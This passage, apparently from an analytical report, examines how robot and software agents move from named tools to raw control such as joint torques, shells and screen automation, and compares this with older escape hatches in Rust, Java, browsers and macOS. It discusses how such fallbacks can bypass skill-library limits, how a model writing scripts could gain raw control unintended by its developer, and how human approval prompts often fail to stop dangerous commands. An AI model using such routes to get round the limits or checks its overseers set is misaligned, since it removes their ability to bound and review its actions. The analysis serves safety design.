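| Learned policy, tuned simulation | 5.2 m/s |

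To tune the simulation, Miller and colleagues recorded the robot's joint movements and searched for friction and motor settings that made the simulated movements match. They then trained a new network in the improved simulation. At full speed, all four of the robot's feet leave the ground at once. The researchers also ran the robot over soapy plastic sheets, and it stayed upright after its feet slipped and even after one knee hit the ground.

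The speed figures are an imperfect comparison with the factory controller. The 1.6 m/s comes from Spot's published specifications, and a company may set a product's top speed lower than its controller could manage, for example to protect people nearby. Miller and colleagues did not compare how often the two controllers fall or how well they carry loads. They are also not independent of the product, because they work at the Robotics and AI Institute, which helped develop the kit, as Boston Dynamics' *Partnership will focus on using reinforcement learning* (2025) states. Even so, a learned policy with joint-level access clearly did something that no sequence of the factory controller's walking commands could do.

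The experiment also shows that some lower-level limits do little to restrict a robot's speed. Spot's limits on joint position and load were active throughout, yet the robot ran more than three times as fast as its specification allows. A collision at that speed involves over ten times as much kinetic energy, since energy grows with the square of speed. Boston Dynamics also offers a limit on joint speed, but customers have to choose to set it.

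The company has been much more restrictive with language-model planners. For a demonstration that grew out of a 2025 hackathon, its engineers connected Spot to a Gemini planning model and asked the model to tidy a living room. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* explains that the model could only direct Spot to move between locations, take pictures, identify objects, grasp them and put them down. A short script for each action turned the model's request into ordinary commands and returned a message, for example that the robot could not pick something up because its hand was full.

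The engineers write that the model had "strict boundaries" and could not invent new capabilities, which kept the robot's behaviour predictable. They add that developers could give it more of Spot's functions "with minimal development". The boundary is therefore easy to move, although joint control would still need its own licence. The engineers call the demonstration an experimental step. Boston Dynamics has brought Gemini to customers for a narrower use, which Automation World's *Boston Dynamics and Google Bring Gemini AI to Spot Robot* (2026) describes as reading gauges and inspecting industrial sites.

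### Torque control for factory arms

Universal Robots, a Danish company, makes robot arms that can work near people. Customers normally command the arms' positions or speeds. In 2025, the company added an interface that lets them set the torque at every joint 500 times a second. Anders Billesø Beck, its vice president of technology, said researchers and teachers increasingly wanted this kind of control, "especially for AI". He expected it to be most useful for assembly and driving screws. The chip company NVIDIA had already used a test version to assemble gears with a policy trained in simulation.

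These are the contact-heavy jobs that gave skill libraries the most trouble in experiments. An arm under position control tends to push harder when something blocks it, because the controller keeps driving it toward its target. With torque control, a program can limit how hard the arm pushes and let it give way. A maker could also package that behaviour as a finished insertion skill, but Universal Robots' customers wanted to develop their own methods.

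The interface began as an early-access release. By December, Universal Robots (2025) was describing it as a standard feature of the arm's software, with no special licence like the one Boston Dynamics requires. Universal Robots makes users responsible for keeping the arm within its safety limits and warns that torque control "bypasses several compliance features", but does not list them. In the same product description, it uses "compliance" to mean an arm's ability to yield to contact, so the warning probably refers to that ability and not to compliance with safety rules.

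The arm's safety system keeps working in torque mode. Universal Robots' manual entry for the command, *direct_torque*, states that the robot stops if it breaks a safety limit. The limits described in the company's *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* include the position and speed of each joint. If the arm exceeds one, the system cuts power to the motors, which is called a category 0 stop.

| Situation | Spot's joint interface | Universal Robots' torque interface |
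|---|---|---|
| The program asks for too much | Spot reduces the commanded position or load to what the joint allows | The arm stops once its movement breaks a safety limit |
| Commands stop arriving | The last command expires at an end time that every command must include | The arm returns to position control |
| A joint moves too fast | Spot enters a safety state, if the customer has set a speed limit | The safety system stops the arm |

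The safety system does not protect the end effector, the gripper or tool on the end of the arm. An arm could drive a screwdriver through a cable while staying within every joint limit. This could also happen under position control, but then a reviewer can at least read the planned path. Under torque control, the path also depends on what the arm touches, so a reviewer cannot tell from the commands alone where the tool will go.

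### How a planner could get the access

Raw control of this kind is older than language-model planners like SayCan, so researchers' early interest in it could not have been a reaction to those planners' limits. The German robot maker KUKA introduced its Fast Research Interface around 2010, and Franka, also German, has offered a similar interface since about 2017. Both let a program on an outside computer send joint commands, including torques, to an arm up to 1,000 times a second.

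The South Korean company Rainbow Robotics offers two levels of control for a four-legged robot. Its *Level 0 Developer Guide* recommends direct joint control to people writing their own walking controller or running a learned one, and a level with ready-made gaits to everyone else.

Boston Dynamics, Universal Robots and Rainbow Robotics all present joint-level access as a way to develop new controllers, including learned ones. None of them says it offers this access because a planner limited to skills was losing to competitors. Their decisions are good evidence that customers want raw control and that makers will sell it, but weak evidence that makers add it as a fallback for a restricted planner. They also don't show how common such decisions are, because companies announce when they open an interface but usually not when they decide to keep one closed.

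A robot's planner is unlikely to use these interfaces directly, partly because of speed. Spot's joint interface works best with at least 100 commands a second, and a large model that needs a second or more to choose its next step cannot keep up. A customer is more likely to train a fast network to control the joints and let the planner call it. For example, a security company could license Spot's joint interface, train a running policy and give the planner a tool called "run to the gate". The planner would still have a list of named tools, but one of them would run a network that Boston Dynamics has never reviewed.

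A planner that is too slow to send rapid commands itself can write a program that sends them. The manual for Universal Robots' arms includes a complete seven-line example that holds the arm in torque mode for ten seconds and then stops it. Torque control is now an ordinary command in the scripting language that customers also use for simple movements. If a developer had already let a language model write and run any script in that language, the software update that added the command would have given the model raw control without the developer deciding to. A filter that accepts only approved commands would still block the new one.

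## How language-model agents went from function calls to shells and screens

Software agents moved towards general control faster than robots did. In March 2023, ChatGPT could change something on another company's service only through functions that company had written for it. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offered assistants that operate ordinary programs through the screen. All three also kept adding named tools, sometimes on the same day they added raw control.

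The table lists the main steps, with the problem that each developer said it was solving.

| Date | Step | What the agent could newly do | Problem the developer named |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins | Call other companies' services, read web pages, run isolated Python | Outdated training data, and output that was only text |
| June 2023 | Function calling | Call functions that any developer describes | Unreliable links between models and tools |
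| October 2024 | Computer use for Claude | Click and type, guided by screenshots | A special tool for every task |
| November 2024 | Model Context Protocol | Use connectors written to a shared standard | A custom integration for every data source |
| January 2025 | Operator | Work on websites through a browser | Uses that specialised interfaces leave out |
| February 2025 | Claude Code | Edit files and run commands in a developer's terminal | Handing over substantial programming tasks |
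| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Combine browsers, a terminal and connectors in one task | Two earlier products that each lacked the other's abilities |
| February 2026 | Screen automation on Android | Operate selected phone apps | Apps without a dedicated integration |
| March 2026 | Computer use in Claude's desktop app | Operate the user's own programs | Services without a connector |
| April 2026 | Computer use in Codex | Operate Mac programs in the background | Programs that other software cannot call |

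### The restrictions of 2023

OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) introduced three kinds of access at once. Companies such as Expedia and Instacart supplied plugins, which described the calls ChatGPT could make to their services. OpenAI's own browser plugin could fetch pages but not submit forms. A code interpreter ran Python that the model wrote, with a firewall blocking internet access.

OpenAI chose these limits for safety. Its testers had found, for example, that plugins without safeguards could send spam and fraudulent emails. The company accepted that blocking internet access made the interpreter less useful, but thought it was the right way to start because it had designed plugins as the safer way to reach the outside world. The model could write any program but needed a plugin to change anything outside the interpreter, which made the design close to a strict skill library.

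The plugins do not seem to have been popular. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about AI tools, noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly said they lacked product-market fit. Willison used the browser and the code interpreter every day but had not found an outside plugin worth returning to. He liked the explanation that people who know what they want can often get it more easily with a few clicks on a website than by asking a chatbot. That explanation has nothing to do with restricted access.

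OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) gave developers a similar mechanism for their own products. A developer describes some functions, and the model picks one and fills in its arguments. One of OpenAI's first examples was a function that lists customers by revenue. Function calling also included open-ended tools from the start, since another of these examples accepted any database query as text and could do whatever the database login allowed.

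### Two answers to missing tools

Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) describes teaching Claude general computer skills "instead of making specific tools" for individual tasks. Claude operated the computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor, clicking and typing.

At first, Claude was bad at operating programs through the screen. It completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test on ordinary desktop programs, or 22.0% when it could take more steps. People complete about 72%. Claude had trouble even with scrolling and dragging. The main attraction must have been that it could now attempt a task in any program with a screen, including programs for which nobody had built a tool.

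A month later, Anthropic tried to make more tools available to AI systems. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented an open standard, MCP, for connecting these systems to data and software. Developers had been building a separate integration for each data source. With MCP, a single connector can serve every assistant that supports the standard. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that 20 of the 30 prominent agents they examined supported MCP.

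MCP enlarges the catalog without limiting what a connector can do. Anthropic's ready-made connectors included one for Puppeteer, a program that controls a web browser. A planner with that connector still makes typed calls but has close to raw control of the browser.

When OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that used websites on a person's behalf, it openly argued that controlling a screen would let an agent cover more tasks. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the screen, mouse and keyboard as a "universal interface" that could reach the "long tail" of uses beyond most AI models. The model behind Operator scored 38.1% on OSWorld. In OpenAI's own trials, the agent built a shopping list in a to-do app 10 times out of 10 but found a suitable house on a property site only 3 times out of 10. Operator could also submit forms, which the 2023 browser could not, and OpenAI relied on the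 model to ask for confirmation before steps such as placing an order.

Terminal agents had access to a command line from the start, rather than a catalog of functions. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* introduced a programming agent that could edit files, run tests and use other command-line tools from its first release. Anthropic wanted developers to delegate substantial engineering work to the agent, and reported that it had finished some tasks in one pass that would take a person 45 minutes or more.

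OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) then announced an agent that combined Operator with deep research, a feature for long online investigations. The agent had two browsers, a terminal and read-only connectors to services such as Gmail. For it to act on a connected site, the user had to log in through the agent's browser. OpenAI had kept the named tools narrow and left the riskier work to the general interface. The terminal had limited network access, while the 2023 interpreter had none. OpenAI acknowledged that the agent's overall risk was higher than before, even with new safeguards.

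### Connectors first, the screen last

Claude's desktop app now has both kinds of access and an order for using them. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* gives the order for Cowork, the part of the app that handles general office work:

1. Claude uses a connector if one exists for the service.
2. Without a connector, it may use a browser, either the app's own or the user's Chrome.
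3. Otherwise it works on the screen, clicking and typing in desktop programs.

Suppose a user wants this month's invoices from three suppliers. One supplier keeps them in a Google Drive folder, so Claude uses the connector. The second has only a web portal, so Claude uses its browser, as Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* suggests for this kind of job. The third supplier's invoices are in an old accounting program on the user's computer, so Claude has to operate that program with mouse and keyboard.

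Anthropic explains the order by speed and reliability. Fetching messages through the Slack connector takes seconds, while finding them on the screen takes much longer and goes wrong more often. Claude should therefore need raw control less often as the catalog improves. But the order is only a preference, so when the catalog has a gap, Claude moves on to a browser or a mouse, whereas a strict skill library would make it refuse. Anthropic does put some apps off-limits by default and has Claude ask before it uses a new one.

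Some customers can automate their work only through computer use. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* quotes one whose agents work in healthcare and insurance systems that have no API through which other software could call them. The customer's longest claims process fell from 32 minutes to 13 with an updated computer-use tool.

The same release added a browser tool that lets the agent select a particular field or button instead of a position on the screen. A log of those actions should be easier to follow than a list of coordinates. The tool would not limit the agent much, since the agent could still press any button on the page.

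OpenAI added screen control to Codex, its coding agent, 24 days after Anthropic's desktop launch. *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) announced the feature together with more than 90 new plugins. According to OpenAI's *Use your computer with Codex*, Codex can "fall back to Computer Use" if an app has no plugin.

Codex already had a shell, so the screen gave it a second form of raw control. OpenAI's *Computer Use* explains that Codex cannot operate terminal programs through the screen because it might then get around the security policies that govern its own commands.

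The timing is consistent with competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, but both may have been building the same obvious feature independently. VentureBeat's *OpenAI drastically updates Codex desktop app* reported that Codex could work across a user's apps in the background and that Claude's desktop app could not. Anthropic now says Claude works in background windows on recent Macs. However, a Codex representative told VentureBeat that the expansion felt natural because the agent already worked on people's computers.

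### Declared functions and screen automation on Android

*The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) describes two ways for Gemini, Google's assistant, to use apps on Android phones. In the first, AppFunctions, app developers write the catalog of functions that Gemini can find and call on the phone. If a user asks for pictures of a cat from Samsung Gallery, for example, Gemini calls the right function and shows the photos in its own window. AppFunctions already worked with calendar, note and task apps when McCullough wrote.

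The second is UI automation, in which Gemini operates an app's ordinary screens. Google is developing it because, according to McCullough, "not every interaction has a dedicated integration yet". The first preview ran on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones and some Pixel 10 models. It covered selected food-delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps in the United States and South Korea. A user could ask Gemini to repeat the last grocery order, watch it work and take over at any point.

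InfoQ's *Google Unveils AppFunctions to Connect AI Agents and Android Apps* calls this screen control a fallback, though Google does not. The term fits, but Google chooses which apps Gemini can control, so its reach is much narrower than control of a whole desktop. Gemini can work through the screens of a supported grocery app even if the app declares no functions, but not those of a banking app outside the selection.

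The word "yet" suggests that Google expects developers to fill the gaps with functions. UI automation could slow this down. McCullough tells developers that it makes their apps available to agents without their writing any code, and a developer whose app already works with Gemini has less reason to write functions. In the office-agent example, cheap raw control removed the commercial case for most new skills in the same way. AppFunctions gives developers more control over how Gemini uses their apps, so those who want that control still have a reason to write functions.

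### Vercel's seventeen tools

Some developers have removed tools instead of adding a fallback beside them. The best-known account is Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools*, from December 2025. Vercel's internal agent, d0, turns employees' questions into database queries. The old version had 17 tools for steps such as searching descriptions of the data, planning a query and checking its syntax. Vercel found that it had to add another patch for every unusual case and readjust the rules for every new model.

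The company says the new version has a single tool, a bash shell, but the published code includes two, the shell and the old version's tool for running queries.

Vercel compared the versions on five queries. The old version answered four and the new one answered all five. A single failure in ten runs would fall on the old version half the time by chance, so the success rates are almost no evidence that the new version is more reliable. The gain in speed is more convincing. Average time fell from 274.8 seconds to 77.4. The old version spent 724 seconds on the query it failed, but even on the other four it averaged about 163 seconds, compared with 62 for the new version.

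The new agent also had less freedom than the headline suggests. Its shell ran in an isolated sandbox, on copies of files that describe the company's data. In the published code, the agent still reaches the data itself through the query tool. The shell mainly replaced lookup tools. Vercel says the change worked only because the files were already clear and consistently named.

*How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* (Schmid, 2026) describes a similar change to a coding agent. Schmid removed every tool except bash and an image viewer, which the model still needed because bash returns only text. He reports that the agent did at least as well as one with separate file tools, but gives no figures. A few months earlier, he had recommended typed tools because a careless command could corrupt a file or flood the model with text. He now has the surrounding program shorten long outputs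 and control access to files and networks.

Schmid cites the bitter lesson in support of this design, but he would still keep some special tools, such as one for the browser, because a single call can click, wait for the page to settle and return a screenshot.

### Developers who kept a catalog

Other developers kept the catalog and changed how the model uses it. In September 2025, the internet company Cloudflare introduced Code Mode, a form of programmatic tool calling for connected MCP tools. Its main reason was that models should perform better when writing code, because they have seen far more ordinary code than tool calls in training. Anthropic offered developers programmatic tool calling two months later, largely to save tokens and steps. In the office experiments by Mak and colleagues, programmatic tool calling only slightly narrowed the shell's lead in completed work.

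Makers of business software have more often kept the agent's actions narrow. Staufer and colleagues found that 8 of the 13 enterprise agents in their index act by using connectors to customer databases and updating records. Their clearest example is Breeze, from the marketing-software company HubSpot. Customers build Breeze agents by filling in templates, and the agents work mainly with HubSpot's own databases and tools. Permissions and user roles determine which tools an agent can use.

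Staufer and colleagues do not report why HubSpot chose this design, but they find that enterprise vendors treat safety mainly as a matter of compliance and data security. A fixed list of actions suits that approach because a company can show the list to an auditor.

The list also matters more on these platforms because there may be little other protection. Seven of the 13 describe optional safeguards but no isolation. Twelve of the 13 support MCP, so a customer might also be able to extend the list with a tool that controls a browser.

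People with individual Anthropic subscriptions can let Claude use their screen, the third step in Claude's order, but companies on Team and Enterprise plans cannot. Those companies can still use the second step, the built-in browser, which administrators control on Enterprise plans. Anthropic gives no reason for the difference.

App-declared functions involve a similar trade-off. Android Authority's *Why Android and iOS will never be enough for an AI-first smartphone* (2026) describes AppFunctions as quite restrictive, because Gemini can use only what apps and the operating system expose. According to the article, Gemini should be able to handle a taxi booking and a shopping list this way, but probably couldn't manage a budget or arrange a whole holiday. The article also lists the ability to block particular functions as a security advantage.

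### A count of ten products

These histories allow a rough test of the prediction that developers of restricted agents end up adding raw control. A product counts as adding a fallback if it meets three conditions:

- It first acted on outside software only through named tools or similarly narrow functions.
- Its developer later gave the planner a shell, a browser or the screen, with effects that reach beyond an isolated container.
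- The planner can use this access during a task, for something that no named tool covers.

The list has ten public products, and for each one the developer's announcements or the index by Staufer and colleagues show how the agent acts. ChatGPT's isolated Python interpreter does not count as raw control, and neither would a low-level interface for human programmers.

| Product | First way of acting on outside software | Later addition | Result |
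|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Plugins | Browser and terminal, July 2025 | Added a fallback |
| Claude's desktop app | MCP connectors | Screen, mouse and keyboard, March 2026 | Added a fallback |
| Gemini on Android | Functions that apps declare | Screen automation in selected apps, February 2026 | Added a fallback |
| HubSpot Breeze | Company databases and business tools | None in the index at the end of 2025 | Kept a closed set |
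| Claude Code | Terminal | Screen, March 2026 | Began with raw control |
| Codex | Terminal | Screen, April 2026 | Began with raw control |
| Gemini CLI | Terminal | Not needed for the count | Began with raw control |
| Perplexity Comet | Browser | Not needed for the count | Began with raw control |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Browser | Not needed for the count | Began with raw control |
| Browser Use | Browser | Not needed for the count | Began with raw control |

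Six of the ten had raw control from the start. The other four began with named tools, and three of them later added raw control as a fallback, as predicted. The fourth kept its closed set.

A stricter test would also require the developer to present raw control as the fallback for missing integrations. Claude's desktop app and Gemini on Android pass. ChatGPT's case is less clear, because OpenAI described the agent as choosing whichever tool was most efficient. Codex has the most explicit fallback, but it fails the first condition because it already had a shell.

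Four products are a very small sample, and the sample is biased in favour of the prediction because companies have little reason to announce that their agents still can't use the screen. The index also leaves out agents built for a single field, such as legal analysis, where a closed set may be easier to maintain.

The table omits the 12 enterprise platforms besides Breeze because their histories are less clear, but including them could change the result. Suppose the eight enterprise agents that work through customer-database connectors include Breeze, began with named tools and have all stayed closed. Then 3 of 11 initially restricted products, or 27%, would have added a fallback. That share is probably too low, since at least one enterprise platform has added one. In 2025, Microsoft gave Copilot Studio a mouse-and-keyboard tool for programs without an API.

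The prediction therefore fits general assistants for individual users, but the count does not settle whether it holds for business software. It does not apply to the six products that began with raw control, because their developers had no such restriction to remove.

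## Low-level access in earlier software, when it was added and when it was withdrawn

Agents that began with named tools have had raw-control fallbacks for less than two years, which is too short to tell whether developers ever remove them. Makers of programming languages, browsers and operating systems have faced a similar choice for decades. They offer programmers a restricted interface that prevents certain kinds of damage, and many also let them bypass it.

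### Rust's unsafe blocks

Rust is a programming language whose compiler rejects code that could misuse memory, for example by reading data after the program has freed it. But configuring hardware, reading a network socket or calling a library written in C requires operations that the compiler cannot check. Programmers can therefore mark a block of code "unsafe", which leaves the other checks on but permits a few extra operations, such as following an unchecked pointer. Evans, Campbell and Soffa (2020), in *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?*, call this an "escape hatch". One argument for allowing it was that people could easily find and audit the marked code.

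Evans and colleagues analysed 15,097 Rust packages from September 2018. Unsafe code appeared in 29.4% of them, and in 52.5% of the most downloaded ones. In a second tally that included dependencies, 35% of packages used unsafe code directly, 38% used it only through a dependency, and 27% did not use it at all. Over 90% of packages had fewer than ten unsafe blocks. Of twenty programmers who answered a survey, 55% said they used unsafe code for speed and 40% because safe Rust was too restrictive.

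The share of Rust packages that use unsafe code has since fallen, although the counts used different methods. *A Mixed-Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* (2024) cites 23.6% for January 2020, and the Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* gives 19.1% for May 2024. Because Rust had grown so much, the smaller share came to 24,362 packages, more than five times the number in the 2018 sample.

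*Is unsafe an Achilles' Heel?* (2023) traced 86.73% of the Rust vulnerabilities it classified to misuse of unsafe functions in the standard library. For *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026), Momeu and Sen had AI agents audit 16 widely used packages, including several that wrap C libraries. The agents found 225 bugs that can cause undefined behaviour, which may crash a program, corrupt its data or have other effects.

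One example involves ssh2, a package for logging in to remote computers. A program calls ssh2 twice to get the login methods a server accepts, and keeps the first result. The second call frees the memory holding that result, so printing it reads freed memory. The program contains no unsafe code, and a line at the top forbids it. In the safety argument for skill libraries, this would be a failure of Premise 1, because the program used only the approved interface but somebody had misjudged what one of the interface's functions could do.

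Such bugs seem to be much rarer across Rust as a whole. *UnsafeChecker* (2026) describes an automated scan of over 100,000 packages. In a random sample of about 10,000, the researchers confirmed 114 bugs in 83 packages, under 1% of the sample. However, automated scanners often miss bugs that depend on the rules of a C library.

Rust's maintainers control the compiler and could remove the `unsafe` keyword, but they have nothing to replace it with. Even a safe function has to contain unsafe code if it calls a C library. Individual projects can still restrict where unsafe code appears. Tock, an operating system written in Rust, prohibits it in certain packages, and *Tock* (2026) reports that the amount of unsafe code stayed steady over a decade while the kernel grew significantly. In the packages that allowed unsafe code, developers often found new uses for it. The project's leaders now think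 they should have built more safe abstractions to guide developers.

A recent rewrite by AI suggests how much unsafe code a large program needs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into Rust in 11 days. About 4% of the new code was in unsafe blocks, most of them a single line long. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 unsafe blocks before release and estimated that safe code could replace about 9,300 of them. The other 4,000 or so would have to stay, largely because Bun relies on C and C++ libraries.

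### Java's internal class

Java's best-known route to low-level access is a class called sun.misc.Unsafe, which Java's owners added in 2002 for use only within the JDK, the standard kit of Java software. According to *JEP 471* (Pressler and Buckley, 2024), a proposal to withdraw most of the class, 79 of its 87 methods access memory directly. Java's owners assumed that only the JDK's own carefully checked code would call it, but Java had no way at the time to keep outsiders from using it. Library authors began using it because it was faster than the official interfaces and could handle blocks of memory above their 2-gigabyte limit.

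*Use at Your Own Risk*, by Mastrangelo, Ponzanelli and colleagues, examined 86,479 archives of compiled Java code in 2015. Only 817 of them, about 1%, called Unsafe directly, but 21,297 (25%) depended on it directly or through other libraries. The true share could be higher, because barely half of the archives listed their dependencies, or lower, because some listed libraries they no longer used.

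The class can break most of Java's guarantees. Freeing memory at an invalid address with it crashes the whole program, whereas ordinary Java code would raise an error the program could handle. Pressler and Buckley add that some library authors skipped the necessary safety checks and others copied code they didn't need from online forums.

Java's owners first planned to close off the class sun.misc.Unsafe in Java 9. *What to do about sun.misc.Unsafe* (Luck, Engelbert and colleagues, June 2015) listed products that relied on the class and gaps in the proposed replacements. JDK 9, released in 2017, closed off other internal interfaces but left this one open because so many libraries used it.

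JDK 9 also introduced an official replacement for some of the methods, and JDK 22 supplied most of the rest. In January 2024, Pressler (2024), in *Draft JEP*, told developers that the vast majority of the methods now had supported replacements and that it was therefore time to start removing them. The plan has five stages:

1. Programmers see a warning when they compile code that uses the methods.
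2. Users see a warning when a program calls one.
3. The call fails with an error, unless the user overrides this.
4. The owners remove the methods for memory that Java manages.
5. They remove the remaining memory methods.

The first stage came with JDK 23 and the second with JDK 24, according to OpenJDK's *Implement JEP 498*. The third could have come with JDK 26, but it is not among the ten proposals in Help Net Security's *Java 26 ships with new cryptography API and HTTP/3 support* (2026). It is also not among the nine in JDK 27, which Oracle's *The Arrival of Java 27!* (2026) announced in September. Java's low-level route is therefore still available, although it is being withdrawn.

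The replacements do not cover every use of Unsafe. Some libraries use it to skip the check that an array position exists, and Pressler and Buckley decided that Java did not need to support this. They decided to keep, for now, a method that creates an object without running its usual set-up code, because some libraries need it to rebuild saved objects and no standard replacement exists.

### Browser plug-ins

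In the 1990s, browsers could do much less than they can now. The Netscape Plug-in API (NPAPI) let other companies extend them with native code, which runs directly on the computer without the limits placed on web pages. Many people first watched video in a browser through such a plug-in. The Chromium Blog's *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013) announced that Google would phase the interface out of Chrome, calling it a leading cause of hangs, crashes and security incidents. By then browsers could do much more without plug-ins, and mobile browsers did not support NPAPI, so sites already had to work without it to reach people on phones.

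A year later, the Chromium Blog's *The Final Countdown for NPAPI* (2014) published monthly launch rates for six plug-ins.

| Plug-in | September 2013 | October 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Silverlight | 15% | 11% |
| Google Earth | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| Unity | 9.1% | 1.9% |
| Java | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Google Talk | 8.7% | 7% |
| Facebook | 6% | 3.0% |

Google treated the decline as a reason to go ahead, even though Silverlight use was still at 11%. But the first column dates from the month Google announced the closure, so some of the decline may have happened because developers knew the interface was closing.

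Frontend Focus reported that Chrome 42 turned NPAPI off by default in 2015. Users and company administrators could turn it back on until September, when Google planned to remove it.

Some people had no replacement for NPAPI. In a discussion titled *Chrome for Linux planning to drop NPAPI support as soon as April*, a user in Mexico complained that taxpayers would have to use Internet Explorer on Windows to meet their obligations. He asked whether Google should have waited for a good alternative, and said he would stop using Chrome until there was one.

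### Kernel extensions on the Mac

A kernel extension is code that runs inside the core of the Mac's operating system. Makers of device drivers, network filters and security software used kernel extensions because their products needed access that ordinary programs did not have. A mistake in one can crash the whole computer. The Eclectic Light Company's *How macOS is moving away from kernel extensions* (2024) points to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update to security software crashed Windows computers around the world. Attackers also valued this access, which the Eclectic Light Company's *Extensions are moving away from the kernel* (2021) describes as the next best thing to installing a malicious kernel. There does not seem to be a public count of how many Mac products used kernel extensions.

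Apple told developers in 2019 that macOS Catalina would be the last version to fully support legacy system extensions. MacRumors' *Apple Begins Warning Users That 'Legacy System Extensions' Won't Work* (2020) reports that Macs began warning users about them in March 2020. The next version, Big Sur, stopped loading many of them by default.

Apple's *Deprecated Kernel Extensions and System Extension Alternatives* gives a separate cut-off for each kernel interface and usually lists a replacement. Security software lost its old monitoring interface in macOS Big Sur and had to move to EndpointSecurity. Apple did not discourage the old audio interface until macOS 12.3. It offered a replacement interface for Bluetooth Low Energy input devices and dropped support for older Bluetooth Classic ones.

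The replacements, called system extensions, run outside the kernel. Apple's own kernel code does the low-level work and passes the results to them. Developers of drivers and security monitors also need Apple's permission to distribute them. Apple has not fully removed support for kernel extensions, but a user who wants one has to approve it and restart the Mac. On Macs with Apple's own chips, the user also has to lower the computer's start-up security.

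### What let the owners close it

| Route | How far it spread | What replaced it | Current position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Rust | 19% of packages directly in 2024 | Nothing that covers calls to C or hardware | Open |
| Java's Unsafe | 1% of archives directly in 2015, 25% with dependencies | Two official memory interfaces | Gives warnings, with removal planned |
| NPAPI | The top plug-in had a 15% monthly launch rate in 2013 | Features built into browsers | Gone from Chrome since 2015 |
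| Mac kernel extensions | No good count | System extensions | Available with approval and, on newer Macs, reduced security |

Low-level access is common, but owners have withdrawn it, or begun to, where they controlled the platform and could offer replacements for most uses. Java is the best evidence that replacements matter, because its owners left a low-level class open in 2017 and started closing it in 2024, once the replacements were ready. In Rust, control alone did not lead to withdrawal. Replacements did not have to cover every use if the owner was willing to abandon the remaining users.

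In the Java and Mac cases, low-level access moved into code that the platform's owner maintains. Apple still runs code in the kernel, and the JDK still handles memory directly. Similarly, reviewed controllers beneath a skill library's primitives still set a robot's torques.

The withdrawals were slow. Java's owners took 22 years to deprecate the memory methods in Unsafe, and NPAPI lasted from the 1990s to 2015. The fact that AI developers have not yet withdrawn their fallbacks is therefore weak evidence that they will keep them. Agents that write their own skills might produce replacements faster, if people can review those replacements.

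### How far the comparison carries

These four cases are hand-picked, three of them because an owner restricted access, so they cannot show how often owners do that. Mastrangelo and colleagues mention that two other programming languages, C# and Racket, also offer unsafe operations. A fair sample would probably include many forms of low-level access that nobody has tried to restrict.

AI developers also have less control over the software their agents use. Apple could stop loading old extensions, which forced their makers to replace them. The maker of a desktop assistant can switch off the assistant's screen control, but it cannot make an accounting software company write a connector. Google is in a stronger position on Android because it controls the operating system and how apps declare functions to Gemini.

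The largest difference is that programmers used these older routes to write fixed code, which they could test and review before anyone ran it, while a planner with a shell writes new commands during the task, possibly after reading an attacker's instructions. One review of an unsafe block in Rust can cover every later run of that block, but approving one shell command does not make the next one safe. Even in Bun, where an AI wrote the unsafe code, the tests and reviews came before the release, so the case is closer to an agent drafting a new skill for review than to one using raw control during a task.

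## Whether a fallback brings the bypass back

A fallback that extends coverage brings bypass back by definition. How much protection survives depends on what surrounds the fallback. A developer can choose among four arrangements, or combine them:

- An *open fallback* lets the planner use raw control whenever it chooses.
- Under *human approval*, a person has to accept each use first.
- With *lower-level limits*, the planner uses raw control freely, but something beneath it blocks certain effects.
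- A *logged-task fallback* stays shut until somebody opens it for one stated purpose. The system records what the planner does with it and shuts it again when the task ends.

The table applies them to the two benefits of a skill library, bounded effects and a readable record.

| Arrangement | Kitchen robot: effects | Kitchen robot: record | Office agent: effects | Office agent: record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
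| Open fallback | Anything the motors can do | Named skills mixed with torques | Anything the machine and its logins allow | Named tools mixed with shell commands |
| Human approval | Anything the motors can do once a person agrees | A stated purpose, then torques | Whatever the person lets through | Each command and who approved it |
| Lower-level limits | Bounded in speed, force and position, but not in what happens to objects | Torques, and any limit the arm reached | Bounded to certain files, networks and records | Commands, and any refused requests |
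| Logged task | Reviewed effects outside the task, if it leaves the kitchen in a safe state | A named task with its torques | Reviewed effects outside the task, if nothing from it keeps running | A named task with its commands |

Even rare use of an open fallback can weaken the review of the ordinary skills. If the kitchen robot uses torque control once and leaves a cup half over the counter's edge, its next push may knock the cup off. Reviewers accepted that push for cups that stood properly on the counter.

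### What people approve

The best data on human approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) reports that the agent asked for approval by default before every file change and shell command. This kept developers from leaving a long job unattended, and some switched the checks off.

Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone proves little, because most commands are probably harmless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

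Anthropic also tested this more directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at work, although they knew they were being evaluated.

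In the earlier model of an office agent, raw control costs $2 per task in expected accidents, and a two-minute check costs $1.33. A reviewer who stops 13.6% of the accidents saves 27 cents per task, about a fifth of the cost of the check. A reviewer who spent the full two minutes on each command would presumably catch more.

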